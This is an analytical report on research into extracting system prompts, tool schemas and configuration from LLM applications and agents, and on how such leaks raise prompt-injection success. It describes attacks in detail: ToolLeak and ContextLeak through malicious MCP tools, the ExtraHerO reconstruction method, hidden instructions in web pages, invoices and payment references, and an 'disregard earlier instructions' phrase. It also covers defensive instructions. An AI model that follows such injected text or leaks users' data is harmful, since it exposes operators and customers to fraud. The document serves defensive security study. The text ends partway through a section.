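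A larger test used custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people build by adding instructions, files and tools. In *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025) tried to extract the instructions of the top-ranked GPTs in each category of OpenAI's store. A basic request worked on 80.2% of them. They tried 12 other methods on the rest, and the most successful, which puts many examples of an assistant complying before the request, worked on 84.2% of those. Together, the two methods would have extracted the instructions of about 97% of the GPTs.

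Tools and files were even easier to extract. Wu and colleagues asked for details of three built-in tools, 40 custom tools and 24 knowledge files, and succeeded every time. They had the same success when they put the request in another program that ChatGPT could read, such as a code editor. Developers who protected their instructions may not have thought to protect their tools.

Wu and colleagues then rebuilt some of the GPTs. They gave the leaked function names and parameters to an assistant that writes formal schemas, and put the resulting schemas into the copies. When they attacked the copies, the information they extracted matched what they had put in. This is good evidence that the method recovers real details, because invented details would not have matched.

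The researchers also added text to the copies telling the model not to reveal the names of tools and files. Leaks of custom components fell to 7.4% when the user asked directly and 22.2% when the request came through another program. The protection is probably weaker than these results suggest, since the researchers tried only the basic request for components, and a real attacker who failed would try something else. Still, the results suggest that such instructions can get a model to withhold function names. Hiding what the functions do is harder, because ordinary customers ask about that too.

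Some developers don't think the tool list is worth hiding. OpenClaw, a personal assistant that people run on their own devices, publishes a list of threats to its software. OpenClaw's *Discovery (AML.TA0008)* gives a low risk rating to attackers finding out its tools by asking, because the tools are generally documented anyway, and mentions no specific protection against it. This is sensible for tools that anyone can look up, but less reassuring for a company whose agent has private tools, because their names may reveal systems that outsiders didn't know existed.

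### Reading the software on one's own computer

Programmers install Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on their own computers. The program assembles the prompt there and sends it to the model, so the text must be in the files Anthropic distributes. A project called Piebald AI recovered it by decompiling the package, which means turning a finished program back into a form people can read.

Zheng and colleagues used Piebald AI's copy to check what they got by asking. When they asked Claude Code for its system prompt, it gave them the text at once. Its subagents refused at first, but the researchers told Claude Code to use extraction strategies on them, and it got their prompts too. The paper's introduction gives the length of Claude Code's own prompt as 6,973 tokens, but its detailed results show that this is the total for five agents:

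| Agent | Tokens extracted |
|---|---|
| General-purpose subagent | 2,181 |
| Command-line subagent | 2,008 |
| Main agent | 1,707 |
| Planning subagent | 638 |
| Code-exploring subagent | 439 |

The extracted prompt for the code-exploring subagent had a similarity of 0.94 to the decompiled one. Both versions forbid the subagent from creating, changing or deleting files, which is better evidence of a match than the score. The wording differed, so decompiling the program is still the better way to get the exact text.

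Anthropic accidentally made Claude Code's tool schemas and configuration easier to learn at the end of March 2026, when it included a source map in version 2.1.88. Programmers use source maps to trace compressed code back to the original. *Inside Claude Code* reports that the file exposed more than 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files, including more than 40 tools. By the time Anthropic removed the package, people had copied the code more than 40,000 times. TechSpot reports that Anthropic described the incident as a packaging mistake caused by human error and said that it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

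NodeSource's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked Claude Code's Entire Source* points out that a source map contains every system prompt, along with the programmers' comments. The leak probably did little to expose the prompts, because people can recover them from an ordinary release. Exposing the code that runs the tools mattered more, because that code isn't in the prompt and nobody could have extracted it by questioning the model.

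Training a model to refuse requests for its prompt can't protect text that people can read without using the model. A developer can keep the prompt off users' computers by adding it on the company's own servers, as a bank's web chat normally does. Some developers see no need to do this. Google and OpenAI, for example, publish the source code of Gemini CLI and Codex CLI.

### Getting the agent to put its prompt in a tool call

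When an agent calls a tool, the model fills in the parameters. If a weather tool has a city parameter, for example, the model fills it in with the city from the conversation. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Red-Teaming Coding Agents from a Tool-Invocation Perspective* that a model will often fill in a parameter with its own hidden instructions if the parameter seems to require them. They call this ToolLeak.

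An attacker connects their own tool to the agent, usually through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding tools. The tool has a required text field, described as the place for the agent's internal instructions. The attacker then gives the agent a task that uses the tool, and the model copies its instructions into the field, although nobody in the conversation has asked for them. The attacker can read them on screen, where many agents preview each tool call, or on the server that receives the call.

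The attacker does all this on their own copy of the agent and needs no victim, because the built-in instructions are the same for everyone who uses that version.

Xie and colleagues think this works because filling in a form doesn't look like the requests that models have learned to refuse. For the leak to happen, the hidden text must be in the model's input when it writes the call, nothing may remove that text on the way, and the attacker must be able to see what arrives. The field must also accept free text, because a field that accepts only a three-letter currency code can't carry a system prompt.

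The researchers tested six coding agents: Cursor, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Cline and Trae. In the first test, they simulated each agent by giving its prompt to five models. The prompts came from a public collection of leaked prompts, so they may not have matched the originals exactly, but the researchers knew what each model was given. They tried each method ten times on every combination of prompt and model.

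ToolLeak's average similarity to the real text ranged from 0.891 for Claude Code to 0.958 for Cline. The older methods, which all rely on asking in the chat, averaged at most 0.691 on any agent. Most of them still averaged above 0.5, even though the replies were often refusals or loose paraphrases.

The copies were far from exact, though. Xie and colleagues also measured how much editing each copy would need to match the original, on a scale where 0 means identical. The averages ranged from 0.375 to 0.647, so ToolLeak either changed a lot of the wording or missed parts of the text.

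The second test used the real products, in 25 combinations of agent and model. The researchers had no reference prompts, so they pooled every sentence that any method extracted and measured the share of that pool each method found in its best of ten attempts. A perfect score therefore means only that the other methods found nothing more. ToolLeak found the largest share in 18 combinations. Ordinary chat requests found a larger share in two, and no method extracted anything in the remaining five.

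These exceptions are the best evidence on whether training could prevent leaks through this route. Of the five combinations that leaked nothing, four used OpenAI's GPT-5 and one used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the model in the two combinations where chat worked better. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-5's training discourages it from writing out its instructions anywhere, possibly with some filtering of tool calls, and that Gemini has a filter on tool calls.

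But the models can't be the whole explanation, because ToolLeak found everything in the pool when either model ran in Cline. Cline is the only one of the six products that requires users to supply their own model access, so the others may have added their own protections.

The simulations, which also called the models directly, support this reading. ToolLeak averaged 0.949 across five models on the simulated Cursor. Even if the other four models had scored a perfect 1, GPT-5 must have scored at least

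5 × 0.949 − 4 = 0.745

which is higher than any older method averaged on that agent. GPT-5 therefore probably leaked Cursor's prompt in the simulation, although it leaked nothing in the real product. Training may still help, particularly if it teaches models to keep the prompt private wherever they write, but these tests don't show how much of the resistance came from training.

The bank's customers couldn't use ToolLeak because they can't add tools to its assistant, but a company that supplies the bank with a tool could. If the bank connects another firm's currency converter, that firm writes the tool's description and receives whatever the assistant puts in the call.

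### Tools that other people install

ToolLeak reveals only what an agent's maker gives to everyone. To learn about a particular person's agent, an attacker has to reach that person's copy. In *ContextLeak* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does this by publishing a tool in a public directory and waiting for people to install it.

ContextLeak targets the user's request, conversation history, or list of installed tools rather than the system prompt. A list of tools can show where someone works and which of their employer's systems their agent can use.

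Merely installing the tool doesn't let it see the conversation, because a tool normally receives only what the agent puts in a call. The tool's name and description therefore have to get the agent to choose it and then to pass on the text the attacker wants. Jia and colleagues trained a model to write such names and descriptions by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and learns from the score each one receives. The score was

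R = 0 if the agent doesn't choose the tool

R = 1 + r if it does

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how completely the call reproduces the target text. For tool lists, r was the share of the user's tools that the call named. The researchers scored the attempts on 800 simulated users with different requests and tools.

In a test of the finished tools on 200 new simulated users, the agent chose the malicious tool for 86% of users when the target was the tool list. For those users, it passed on an average of 65% of the names of their other tools. The average across all users, counting the rest as zero, is about 56%. Some of the names it passed on were wrong.

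The attack also worked on models that the researchers hadn't trained it on. With OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the agent chose the tool for 85% of users and passed along 84% of the names. Jia and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be more vulnerable because they follow a tool's description more faithfully.

The attack was less successful against a real product. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 20 tools to choose from, picked the malicious one in 22 of 100 tests. The text it then passed on had an average similarity of 0.96 to the target. A 22% risk per task is still high for someone who uses an agent all day. If the risk were the same and independent for every task, the agent would pick a malicious tool at least once in ten tasks about 92% of the time. The real figure could be lower, because the agent may pick some malicious tools repeatedly and others never.

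Users would have trouble spotting these tools because the descriptions read like ordinary documentation and contain no obvious instruction to steal anything. Four detectors that Jia and colleagues tested missed between 97% and 100% of the malicious descriptions.

Training a model to refuse requests for its system prompt wouldn't stop ContextLeak, which doesn't target the prompt. Training it never to share the user's text would make many legitimate tools useless, since a translation tool, for example, needs the text it translates. The model would have to learn how much of the conversation each tool needs, which is much harder than recognising a request for the prompt.

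### Configuration files and dashboards

Someone who can open an agent's settings can read them directly instead of tricking the model into revealing them. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* lists the kinds of publicly accessible files that attackers look for. These include system prompts, lists of connected tools, "skills" that combine instructions with scripts, and files that control how the agent runs.

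Many of these files also contain API keys and other credentials, because the agent needs them to use outside services. MITRE's *Credentials from AI Agent Configuration* notes that developers could store them in encrypted vaults but, for convenience, often put them somewhere less protected.

In January 2026, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control panels for ClawdBot, as OpenClaw was then called, on the public internet. According to MITRE's account, some had no login, and he bypassed the login on others through a configuration error. The settings contained keys for Anthropic's models and credentials for Telegram and Slack. O'Reilly also got the system prompt by asking for it in the chat, but it was among the least valuable things he could reach. He could run commands through the agent, which in at least one case gave him full control of the isolated environment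 it ran in.

An outsider who can't open an agent's configuration files may be able to get the agent to send them. Backslash Security demonstrated this in June 2025 with an MCP tool that reads web pages for Cursor. According to MITRE, instructions hidden on a page told Cursor to run a command that would send the user's configuration files, including credentials, to the attacker. Cursor would run the command only if the user approved it. Better training might help a model ignore such instructions, but it can't protect files that an attacker opens directly.

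The bank's assistant runs on the bank's servers, so a customer can't unpack its software or open its settings. Employees and contractors who maintain it may be able to do both. If the bank released an agent for customers to install on their laptops, and the program built its prompts there, every customer who installed it would have a copy of the transfer tool's schema.

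## How much configuration knowledge helps an attacker

What matters to the bank about a leaked prompt or tool schema is how much more often an attack works when the attacker has it. Li and colleagues call this difference adversarial utility:

U = ASR(with) − ASR(without)

where ASR is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. If an injection works on 20% of attempts without the prompt and 30% with it, the prompt's adversarial utility is 10 points.

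### Four ways to use a configuration

An attacker can use what they know about an application to make injected text look like part of it. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr ran automated attacks in *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging software and plants the attacker's text in content the agent reads. Injections presented as messages from an administrator often worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, but mostly failed on OpenAI's GPT-5. The ones that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary content. One was a bill with the attacker's account in its payment details. GPT-5 questioned the account number but still used it in its plan. Another presented deleting a file as a required step before creating a calendar event. To write text like this, an attacker needs to know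 what the agent reads and does, though a good guess may be enough.

Knowing the names of real tools and parameters also helps an attacker, but probably less than it seems. The model writes each call, and it already has the list of tools in its input. Hofer and colleagues point out that an injection can therefore rely on information the agent has instead of containing it. A fraudster could ask for a payment in plain English and leave the assistant to find `transfer_funds`. The exact names should matter more when the attacker needs something unusual, such as a value in the optional `staff_approval_id` field.

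Attackers can also look for exceptions and thresholds in the rules. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker called CRAFT that reads a company's policy before it talks to the company's agent. One part picks out the rules that apply to a request, another plans a false story, and a third lists true facts to leave out. For example, to cancel a ticket that doesn't qualify, CRAFT might claim to have bought insurance and avoid mentioning that the ticket is basic economy.

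CRAFT got an airline's agent to break its policy in 70.0% of attempts. A simulated customer who asked for the same things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5% of attempts, and in 57.5% of cases when allowed three tries. The comparison doesn't show how much knowing the policy helped, because CRAFT had both the policy and a plan for deceiving the agent, while the ordinary customer had neither. Someone skilled at deception who had never read the policy might have done nearly as well. Airlines also publish many such rules for their passengers.

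Finally, an attacker who has the prompt and the schemas can build a replica with simulated tools and rehearse on it. Even a perfect copy of the bank's prompt seems to be of limited use for rehearsal, though, if the replica's model behaves differently from the bank's. Hofer and colleagues took injections that had worked on Qwen3-4B, made by a program that searches for effective strings of tokens, and tried them unchanged on seven other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, up to 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These strings were mostly gibberish, and injections in ordinary language may carry over better. An attacker who knows which commercial model the bank uses can usually pay to use the same one.

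### Rebuilding a prompt piece by piece

Li and colleagues measured adversarial utility using prompts they had extracted themselves. They designed their extraction method, ExtraHerO, for long, structured prompts and for applications that hide most of what the model writes, both of which make extraction harder. When they tried an older attack on their 150 test prompts, its copies got gradually worse across the five levels of complexity, from short personas to long commercial prompts. The copies also got worse when the model wrote its reasoning, tool calls and answer in separate parts and a script passed on only the answer.

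ExtraHerO starts from an outline of a typical system prompt, with sections for the role, input format, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. It roughly fills in the whole outline, then works on one section at a time. One model sends the application questions about that section, such as how it handles a task. A second model compares each reply with the outline, updates its guess at the prompt and writes a note on what is still missing. The first model uses the note to write its next question. Li and colleagues call the note a "text gradient" because it guides the search as a mathematical gradient would.

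A third model decides when to stop. After each round i, it calculates how much new text the reconstruction has gained:

IG = |Tᵢ \ Tᵢ₋₁| / |Tᵢ₋₁|

where Tᵢ is the set of different tokens in the reconstruction after round i, and the numerator counts those that were not there a round earlier. If a reconstruction with 200 different tokens gains 10 new ones, IG is 5%. The third model also checks whether successive notes ask for similar things. If they do and little new text is arriving, the search of that part is finished. If the notes stay similar while the text keeps changing a lot, the application may be inventing its answers, so ExtraHerO starts again from a different angle.

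Most of the method's improvement over a plain request comes from the notes. In a test of the separate components, a plain request produced copies that averaged 29% similarity in meaning to the real prompts. Adding the notes raised the average to 75%, and the complete method reached 78%.

### How good the copies were

Li and colleagues judged the copies by fidelity and functionality. Fidelity is how closely a copy matches the real prompt, measured by shared wording, similarity in meaning and the share of structural keywords recovered, including function names and parameters. To test functionality, they ran the same user queries with the copy and with the real prompt and compared the results.

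On a chatbot running GPT-4o, ExtraHerO's copies averaged 75% for similarity in meaning but recovered only 31% of the keywords. Results varied widely between prompts. For the warehouse assistant, it recovered all the keywords, including the names of three functions and the rule to consider reordering when stock falls below 10 units. But the copy also listed duties that the real prompt doesn't mention, such as regulatory compliance, and an attacker without the original couldn't have told which parts were real.

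The functionality test for chatbots was easier to pass. It used ten general questions, such as what the assistant's role was and how it would approach a task. A copy could answer these well and still contain none of the original's thresholds, so a high score wouldn't show that an attacker could use the copy to rehearse an attack on a particular rule. ExtraHerO's advantage over earlier methods on this test was also small, at 2.3 points.

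The researchers then tested six agents that operate screens: two for phones, two for web browsers and two for PCs. They displayed their questions on a web page, where the agent typed its answers into a box. The copies scored between 78% and 87% for similarity in meaning. Keyword recovery ranged from 4% for SeeAct, a web agent with very long tool descriptions, to 77% for MobileAgent. The copy for AppAgent, which operates a phone, included the functions for tapping, typing and swiping, with their parameters.

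The functionality test was stricter for agents because it also checked whether the copy chose the same actions as the original. Copies made with earlier methods mostly failed, although their written answers were fairly similar to the original's. ExtraHerO's copies chose many more of the right actions.

### Injection success with and without the prompt

Li and colleagues measured adversarial utility on the chatbot by trying to make it print a predetermined sentence, first without an extracted prompt and then with prompts extracted by six methods. PRSA and T-GPS are earlier methods that, like output2prompt, reconstruct a prompt from an application's answers.

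| Source of the extracted prompt | Similarity in meaning | Keywords recovered | Injection success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 13.33% |
| output2prompt | 41% | 0.3% | 40.67% |
| PRSA | 63% | 5% | 52.67% |
| Plain requests | 50% | 17% | 54.00% |
| Asking the model to continue its prompt | 61% | 20% | 66.67% |
| T-GPS | 59% | 10% | 70.67% |
| ExtraHerO | 75% | 31% | 76.67% |

Adversarial utility therefore ranged from

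40.67 − 13.33 = 27.34 points

with output2prompt to

76.67 − 13.33 = 63.34 points

with ExtraHerO. The paper's text gives an improvement of only 6.67% for the worst method, which doesn't match its own table. Its abstract gives ExtraHerO an average improvement of 6.0% in adversarial utility on chatbots, but this is its lead over T-GPS and not the value of having a prompt. The percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 150, so the researchers probably made one attempt per prompt. On that basis, ExtraHerO's lead over T-GPS was nine successes, which could be due to chance. The gap between 20 successes without a prompt and 115 with ExtraHerO's copies could not.

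### Why 63 points is too high

The gap isn't all due to knowledge, because Li and colleagues also changed the wording of the attack. Without an extracted prompt, they told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions and print the sentence. With one, they asked it to print the same sentence to acknowledge that it had received some text, and then pasted in the extracted prompt. The second request is much milder, and models have had years of training against demands to disregard their instructions, so the 13.33% may be low because of the wording.

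The output2prompt result makes this explanation more likely. Its copies contained almost none of the real prompts' keywords, but success still tripled when the researchers used them. It seems unlikely that an attacker could have learned much from such vague text. A good part of the increase probably came from the milder request, or from the presence of a long passage that looked like a system prompt.

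Comparing the extraction methods with each other is fairer, because the wording of the request stayed the same and only the pasted text changed. If output2prompt's copies are a rough stand-in for text that contains no real knowledge, ExtraHerO's 63 points divide as follows:

63.34 = (76.67 − 40.67) + (40.67 − 13.33) = 36.00 + 27.34

About 36 points would then come from the better content and 27 from the new wording and the added text. This division is approximate because the copies differed in length and layout as well as accuracy, and output2prompt's copies did convey the general subject of some prompts. Injection success also didn't follow keyword recovery closely, since T-GPS recovered fewer keywords than plain requests but led to more successful injections.

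The attacker's goal, making the chatbot print a sentence, was also unusually easy. It doesn't require knowing the system prompt, and no rule in the prompts specifically forbade it. Li and colleagues suggest that injected text works better when it resembles the system prompt because the model has trouble telling the two apart. If they are right, the experiment mainly measured the benefit of imitating the application's format. The benefit could be larger or smaller when an attacker is trying to get past a rule such as the bank's transfer limit.

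The test on agents is closer to a realistic use of configuration knowledge. The attacker was a website owner who wanted to stop agents from completing their users' tasks. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker used the page to instruct the agent to finish at once. When an extracted prompt was available, a separate model searched it for an action that would end the task, and the attacker instructed the agent to take that action. The wording was otherwise nearly the same, so the main difference was that the attacker could name a real action.

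Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO's copies of the prompts greatly increased attack success on most of the agents. The 30.5% in their abstract is again an average lead over other extraction methods, so it doesn't measure how much a prompt helps compared with having none. Success fell on BrowserUse, a web agent, but the researchers could instead send it to a useless page using a tab-opening function they had also extracted. They didn't test a guessed action name, such as "stop" or "finish", which may have worked well enough on some agents.

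### A control that would isolate knowledge

A better experiment would use the same request every time and change only the text that follows it. It would compare:

- no added text
- the system prompt of an unrelated application, of about the same length
- a prompt that a model has guessed from the application's public description
- the extracted prompt
- the real prompt

The unrelated prompt would show how much an attacker gains just by adding text that looks like instructions. The difference between the guessed prompt and the real one would measure what secrecy protects, since anyone can guess. For the bank's assistant, a guess would probably include a daily limit and a rule against discussing other customers, but not the fraud alert at $1,500.

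*ChatInject* (2025) isolates the effect of chat formatting by injecting the same content once as plain text and once with the model's own markers for system and user messages. Any difference in success therefore comes from the markers, not from a better-worded request.

A skilled attacker would read the system prompt and design an attack around it, not just paste it into an injection. Researchers could measure how much this helps by giving two groups of attackers the same goal, tools and number of attempts, and showing the real prompt to only one group.

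### What a name is worth

Two older experiments varied only what the attacker knew, but they tested very small pieces of knowledge. *AgentDojo* used an injection that poses as an important message from the user to the model, and compared a version that addressed a GPT-4o agent in general terms with one that named the user and the model. A year later, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison with a banking agent, using attacks meant to make the agent send out personal data it had seen during its work.

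| How the injection referred to the user and the model | Success in *AgentDojo* | Success in Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General terms for both | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Correct user name | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Correct model name | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both names correct | 47.7% | 16.79% |
| Wrong user name | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model name | 23.7% | 11.1% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 percentage points in *AgentDojo* and 4.1 in the banking study by Alizadeh and colleagues. Neither increase is strong evidence. In *AgentDojo*'s full set of 629 test cases, 1.9 points is about 12 cases. The banking study's main test combined 16 user tasks with four requests for data, and if the study used the same 64 combinations here, its increase is two or three cases.

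Wrong guesses lowered success in both studies, but by very different amounts. Suppose an attacker believes with probability q that a user's name is correct. In *AgentDojo*, using the name helps on average only if

0.3q > 22.6(1 − q)

so the attacker has to be about 99% sure. With the banking study's numbers, the condition is

3.11q > 1.59(1 − q)

and 34% is enough. This disagreement matters less than it might seem, because an attacker who isn't sure can leave the name out and lose very little.

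*AgentDojo* compared four versions of the attack and found that changing the wording of the injection had a larger effect than knowing the names. Choosing the best version for each task raised success by another 10 points. This takes several attempts but no inside knowledge. In the banking study, choosing the best version added 2.5 points, less than the 4.1 from knowing both names.

Names are also a poor proxy for a system prompt. Anyone who has paid a bank customer probably already knows the customer's name, and the name contains no information about the assistant's rules.

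Hofer and colleagues gave some attackers much more knowledge. These attackers knew exactly what the user had asked for and which files and messages the agent could see. Others had to write one injection that would work across many tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the informed attackers succeeded 44.6% of the time and the others 45.2%. On GPT-5, the rates were 4.5% and 4.7%.

But both groups knew how the agent worked. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, the researchers assumed that every attacker had the prompt templates and tool schemas, so the results can't show how much those help. The attackers who didn't know the task had also practised on similar ones. When they had practised only on office, banking and messaging tasks, they never succeeded against a travel agent running on GPT-5. Knowing what kind of work an agent does seems to help, even if the details of a particular task add little.

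### Real and invented tool descriptions

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of real and guessed configuration. The paper's attack, ToolSiphon, is designed to copy the records behind one of an agent's tools, such as a collection of medical consultations, through ordinary questions to the agent. It first has to get the agent to choose the target tool out of ten, two of which do similar work to the target.

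ToolSiphon does this by looking for phrases that fit the target tool's description but not those of similar tools. It gives each phrase c a score:

m(c) = α(c) − β(c)

where α is the phrase's similarity to the target tool's description and β is its greatest similarity to any phrase from the competing tools' descriptions. For a tool that searches court cases, "legal question" would score low if another tool searches statutes, while "earlier rulings" would score higher.

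The test compared an attacker who had rough descriptions of the agent's other tools with one who had none and asked a model to invent five plausible competing tools. Everything else was the same, including the limit of 200 questions. Across six sets of 200 records, the ToolSiphon attack recovered an average of 74.3% with the real descriptions and 66.3% with the invented ones. Knowing the other tools therefore raised recovery by 8 percentage points, but the attack worked fairly well without that knowledge.

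However, the attacker needed a decent description of the target tool. Zang and colleagues tested this on three of the six sets, with an attacker that relied on invented competitors. They shortened the target's description or deleted or replaced words in it, and the most damaging change reduced recovery from 65.3% to 52.3%. An attacker can often get this description from the application's advertising, which would normally mention a service such as medical advice.

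Learning from the agent's answers helped more than studying the tool descriptions. On the same three sets, an attack without either technique recovered 16.7% of the records. Comparing tool descriptions raised this to about 29%. When the attack instead picked out names and other specific details from each answer and used them in later questions, it recovered 56.7%.

ToolSiphon's results don't transfer directly to prompt injection, because its questions look like a normal customer's and don't ask the agent to break a rule. The attacker also didn't have the tools' exact names or parameters in either version, so Zang and colleagues tested only how much it helps to know roughly what each tool does.

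### Searching without the prompt

An attacker who can make many attempts may not need the system prompt. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that improves prompt injections by trial and error. The program has no access to the agent's prompt or design and uses only whether each attack succeeded.

AgentVigil starts with injection templates from published research and other sources. In each round, it uses an upper confidence bound, as JustAsk does, to pick a promising template, then has a small model shorten, expand or rephrase it, or combine it with another. It tries the new version on a range of tasks and scores it on how often it works, with a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier version failed.

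After ten rounds, AgentVigil reached a 71% success rate on *AgentDojo* tasks with an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 38% for the benchmark's handwritten attacks. On a set of web tasks with GPT-4o, AgentVigil reached 70%, compared with 36%. With o3-mini, its injections also succeeded on 65% of tasks that weren't used to develop them, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks.

These numbers are about as high as ExtraHerO's best result, but the two can't be compared directly because the goals and agents were different, and making an agent send an email is harder than making a chatbot print a sentence. In the tests on new tasks, Wang and colleagues also counted a task as compromised if any of five injections worked, so 65% is not the chance that a single injection succeeds.

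AgentVigil's starting templates already succeeded on 63% of the *AgentDojo* tasks and 54% of the web tasks, and ten rounds of search added only 8 and 16 percentage points, respectively. Much of the advantage came from collecting good public examples, which requires knowledge of attacks in general but not of the target's configuration.

AgentVigil's attacker never sees the system prompt but does have some information, since the templates have blanks for the model's name and the user's task. Wang and colleagues didn't run their program with the system prompt available, so we don't know whether it would have found better injections or found them sooner.

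Attackers also need to do their trial and error on the model they are targeting. Injections developed against o3-mini worked on 19% of new tasks with GPT-4o, while handwritten attacks worked on 25%. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the injections developed against o3-mini worked on 4% and the handwritten attacks on 8%.

### Many attempts or one

An attacker can use repeated attempts in place of configuration knowledge if they can see whether each attempt worked, can try again after a failure, and face the same application each time. The value of this knowledge then depends partly on how often the bank catches a failed attempt. The table shows the attacker's chance of getting through before being shut out, p / (p + (1 − p)d), for different chances d that a failure ends the attack. It uses Li and colleagues' success rates of 13.33% and 76.67% for p. This assumes that knowledge explains the whole difference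 between the two rates, which favors the case for secrecy.

| Chance that a failure ends the attack | Success without the prompt | Success with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 75% | 99% |
| 50% | 24% | 87% |
| 100% | 13% | 77% |

With unlimited attempts, knowing the system prompt only saves the attacker time, reducing the average number of attempts needed from 7.5 to 1.3. When the first failure ends the attack, knowing the prompt makes success almost six times as likely. The calculation treats each attempt as independent, but a real attacker learns from failures, so knowing the prompt matters less than calculated in every row except the last.

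The fraudster who hides instructions in a payment reference can test them before targeting a customer, who might notice a strange payment and call the bank. The fraudster can open an account at the same bank, send it small payments with different references, and ask the assistant to list recent transactions. Because the assistant has the same prompt and tools for every customer, an injection that works on the fraudster's own account has a good chance of working on someone else's. The bank can detect this testing only if it monitors payment references as well as chat messages.

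An attacker's attempt is truly blind when outsiders can't use the application. Suppose the bank also has an internal agent that reads suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. A dishonest supplier can send it an invoice with hidden instructions but can't see how the agent responds. The only feedback is whether the money arrives, perhaps weeks later, and a failed attempt may end the contract. So the supplier can't learn by trial and error which tools the agent has or how large a payment must be to require a manager's approval.

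None of these experiments compares blind attackers who have the real prompt with blind attackers who don't, so the size of the benefit is unknown. The benefit is probably largest for applications like the invoice agent, whose prompts are also the easiest to keep secret because only a few employees can query the agent. If one of those employees leaks the prompt and names the model, the supplier can build a replica, test a hundred invoices on it and send the bank the one that worked best.

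## Whether defences against extraction work, and what they cost

If a leaked prompt helps even some attackers, the bank has a reason to make leaks rarer. It can instruct the model to keep the prompt private. It can also check each reply before the customer sees it, look for suspicious questions, or replace the readable prompt with numbers that the model can follow but can't easily repeat.

### Instructions not to reveal the prompt

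A defensive instruction takes a minute to add and can be used with any model. Zheng and colleagues tested two versions on four models, using prompts they had written into the models' input themselves. The plain version was one sentence asking the model not to share its configuration. The detailed version, about 2,500 characters long, described the kinds of request that their attacking agent, JustAsk, makes and told the model to refuse any it noticed. The table shows how similar the extracted text was to the real prompt.

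| Model | No instruction | Plain instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain instruction lowered the average by 6%, and Grok accounted for more than half of that drop. Claude did slightly worse with the instruction than without it, though the 0.016 change could easily be chance. The detailed instruction lowered the average by 18% and helped on every model.

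The test favoured the detailed instruction because the instruction listed the strategies the attacker was using. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless call 18% the practical upper bound for protection by wording alone. They tried only one detailed wording, so they can't know that. *PSM* (2025) uses a model to search for wordings that reduce leaks while keeping the assistant useful, without needing access to the protected model's weights.

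It is also unclear what score would mean that nothing leaked, because a model could do well on these generic prompts just by giving its usual self-description. Suppose that a self-description would score 0.5. The detailed instruction would then have removed

(0.719 − 0.587) / (0.719 − 0.5) = 60%

of the leakage that it could have removed, and the plain one 20%. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure this floor, so their results are compatible with weak protection or with fairly strong protection.

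Li and colleagues told a chatbot to ignore requests for its instructions and ran six extraction methods against it. They found a much larger effect on one measure and a small one on another.

| Extraction method | Keywords recovered, without → with the instruction | Similarity in meaning, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 13.44% → 2.67% | 54.08% → 49.42% |
| Asking the model to continue its prompt | 24.92% → 14.81% | 62.54% → 47.41% |
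| output2prompt | 1.11% → 1.79% | 42.40% → 43.18% |
| PRSA | 5.36% → 7.42% | 58.38% → 61.00% |
| T-GPS | 19.80% → 12.79% | 63.66% → 63.66% |
| ExtraHerO | 49.90% → 14.60% | 81.41% → 72.64% |

ExtraHerO's keyword score fell by 71%, but its similarity score fell by only 11%. Without the instruction, it scored higher than in the paper's main experiment, so the researchers probably used an easier set of prompts here.

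Similarity scores mostly reflect a text's subject, so an instruction can keep most of a prompt's details from leaking and barely change the score. Zheng and colleagues measured only similarity, and their prompts contained few details. They might have found a larger effect too if they had counted leaked keywords from a detailed prompt.

The results also depend on the attack used. JustAsk changes its strategy after a refusal, whereas Li and colleagues counted an attack as failed once the application's defence recognised and refused it. They also note that none of their six methods was designed to get past a defence. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* also found defensive instructions effective, but its attacks were handwritten and counted as successful only if they recovered the exact text. Output2prompt and PRSA did no worse with the instruction in place,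 because both infer the prompt from ordinary answers without asking for it.

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation of why these instructions fail. A model gives each token in its input a score s and converts the scores into weights, which determine how much each token influences the next word:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

Attention weights are computed with an exponential, so a token whose score is 2 points higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. Yang and colleagues found that when a model starts to leak, attention shifts from the defensive instruction to the attacker's request, which they call attention drift. Their defence, AREA, places a short series of trained numbers after the instruction to shift attention back. Assistants using AREA leaked about as little as those using the best earlier defences and were over 33% more usable on average, but training it requires access to the model's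 parameters.

### Checking replies before they go out

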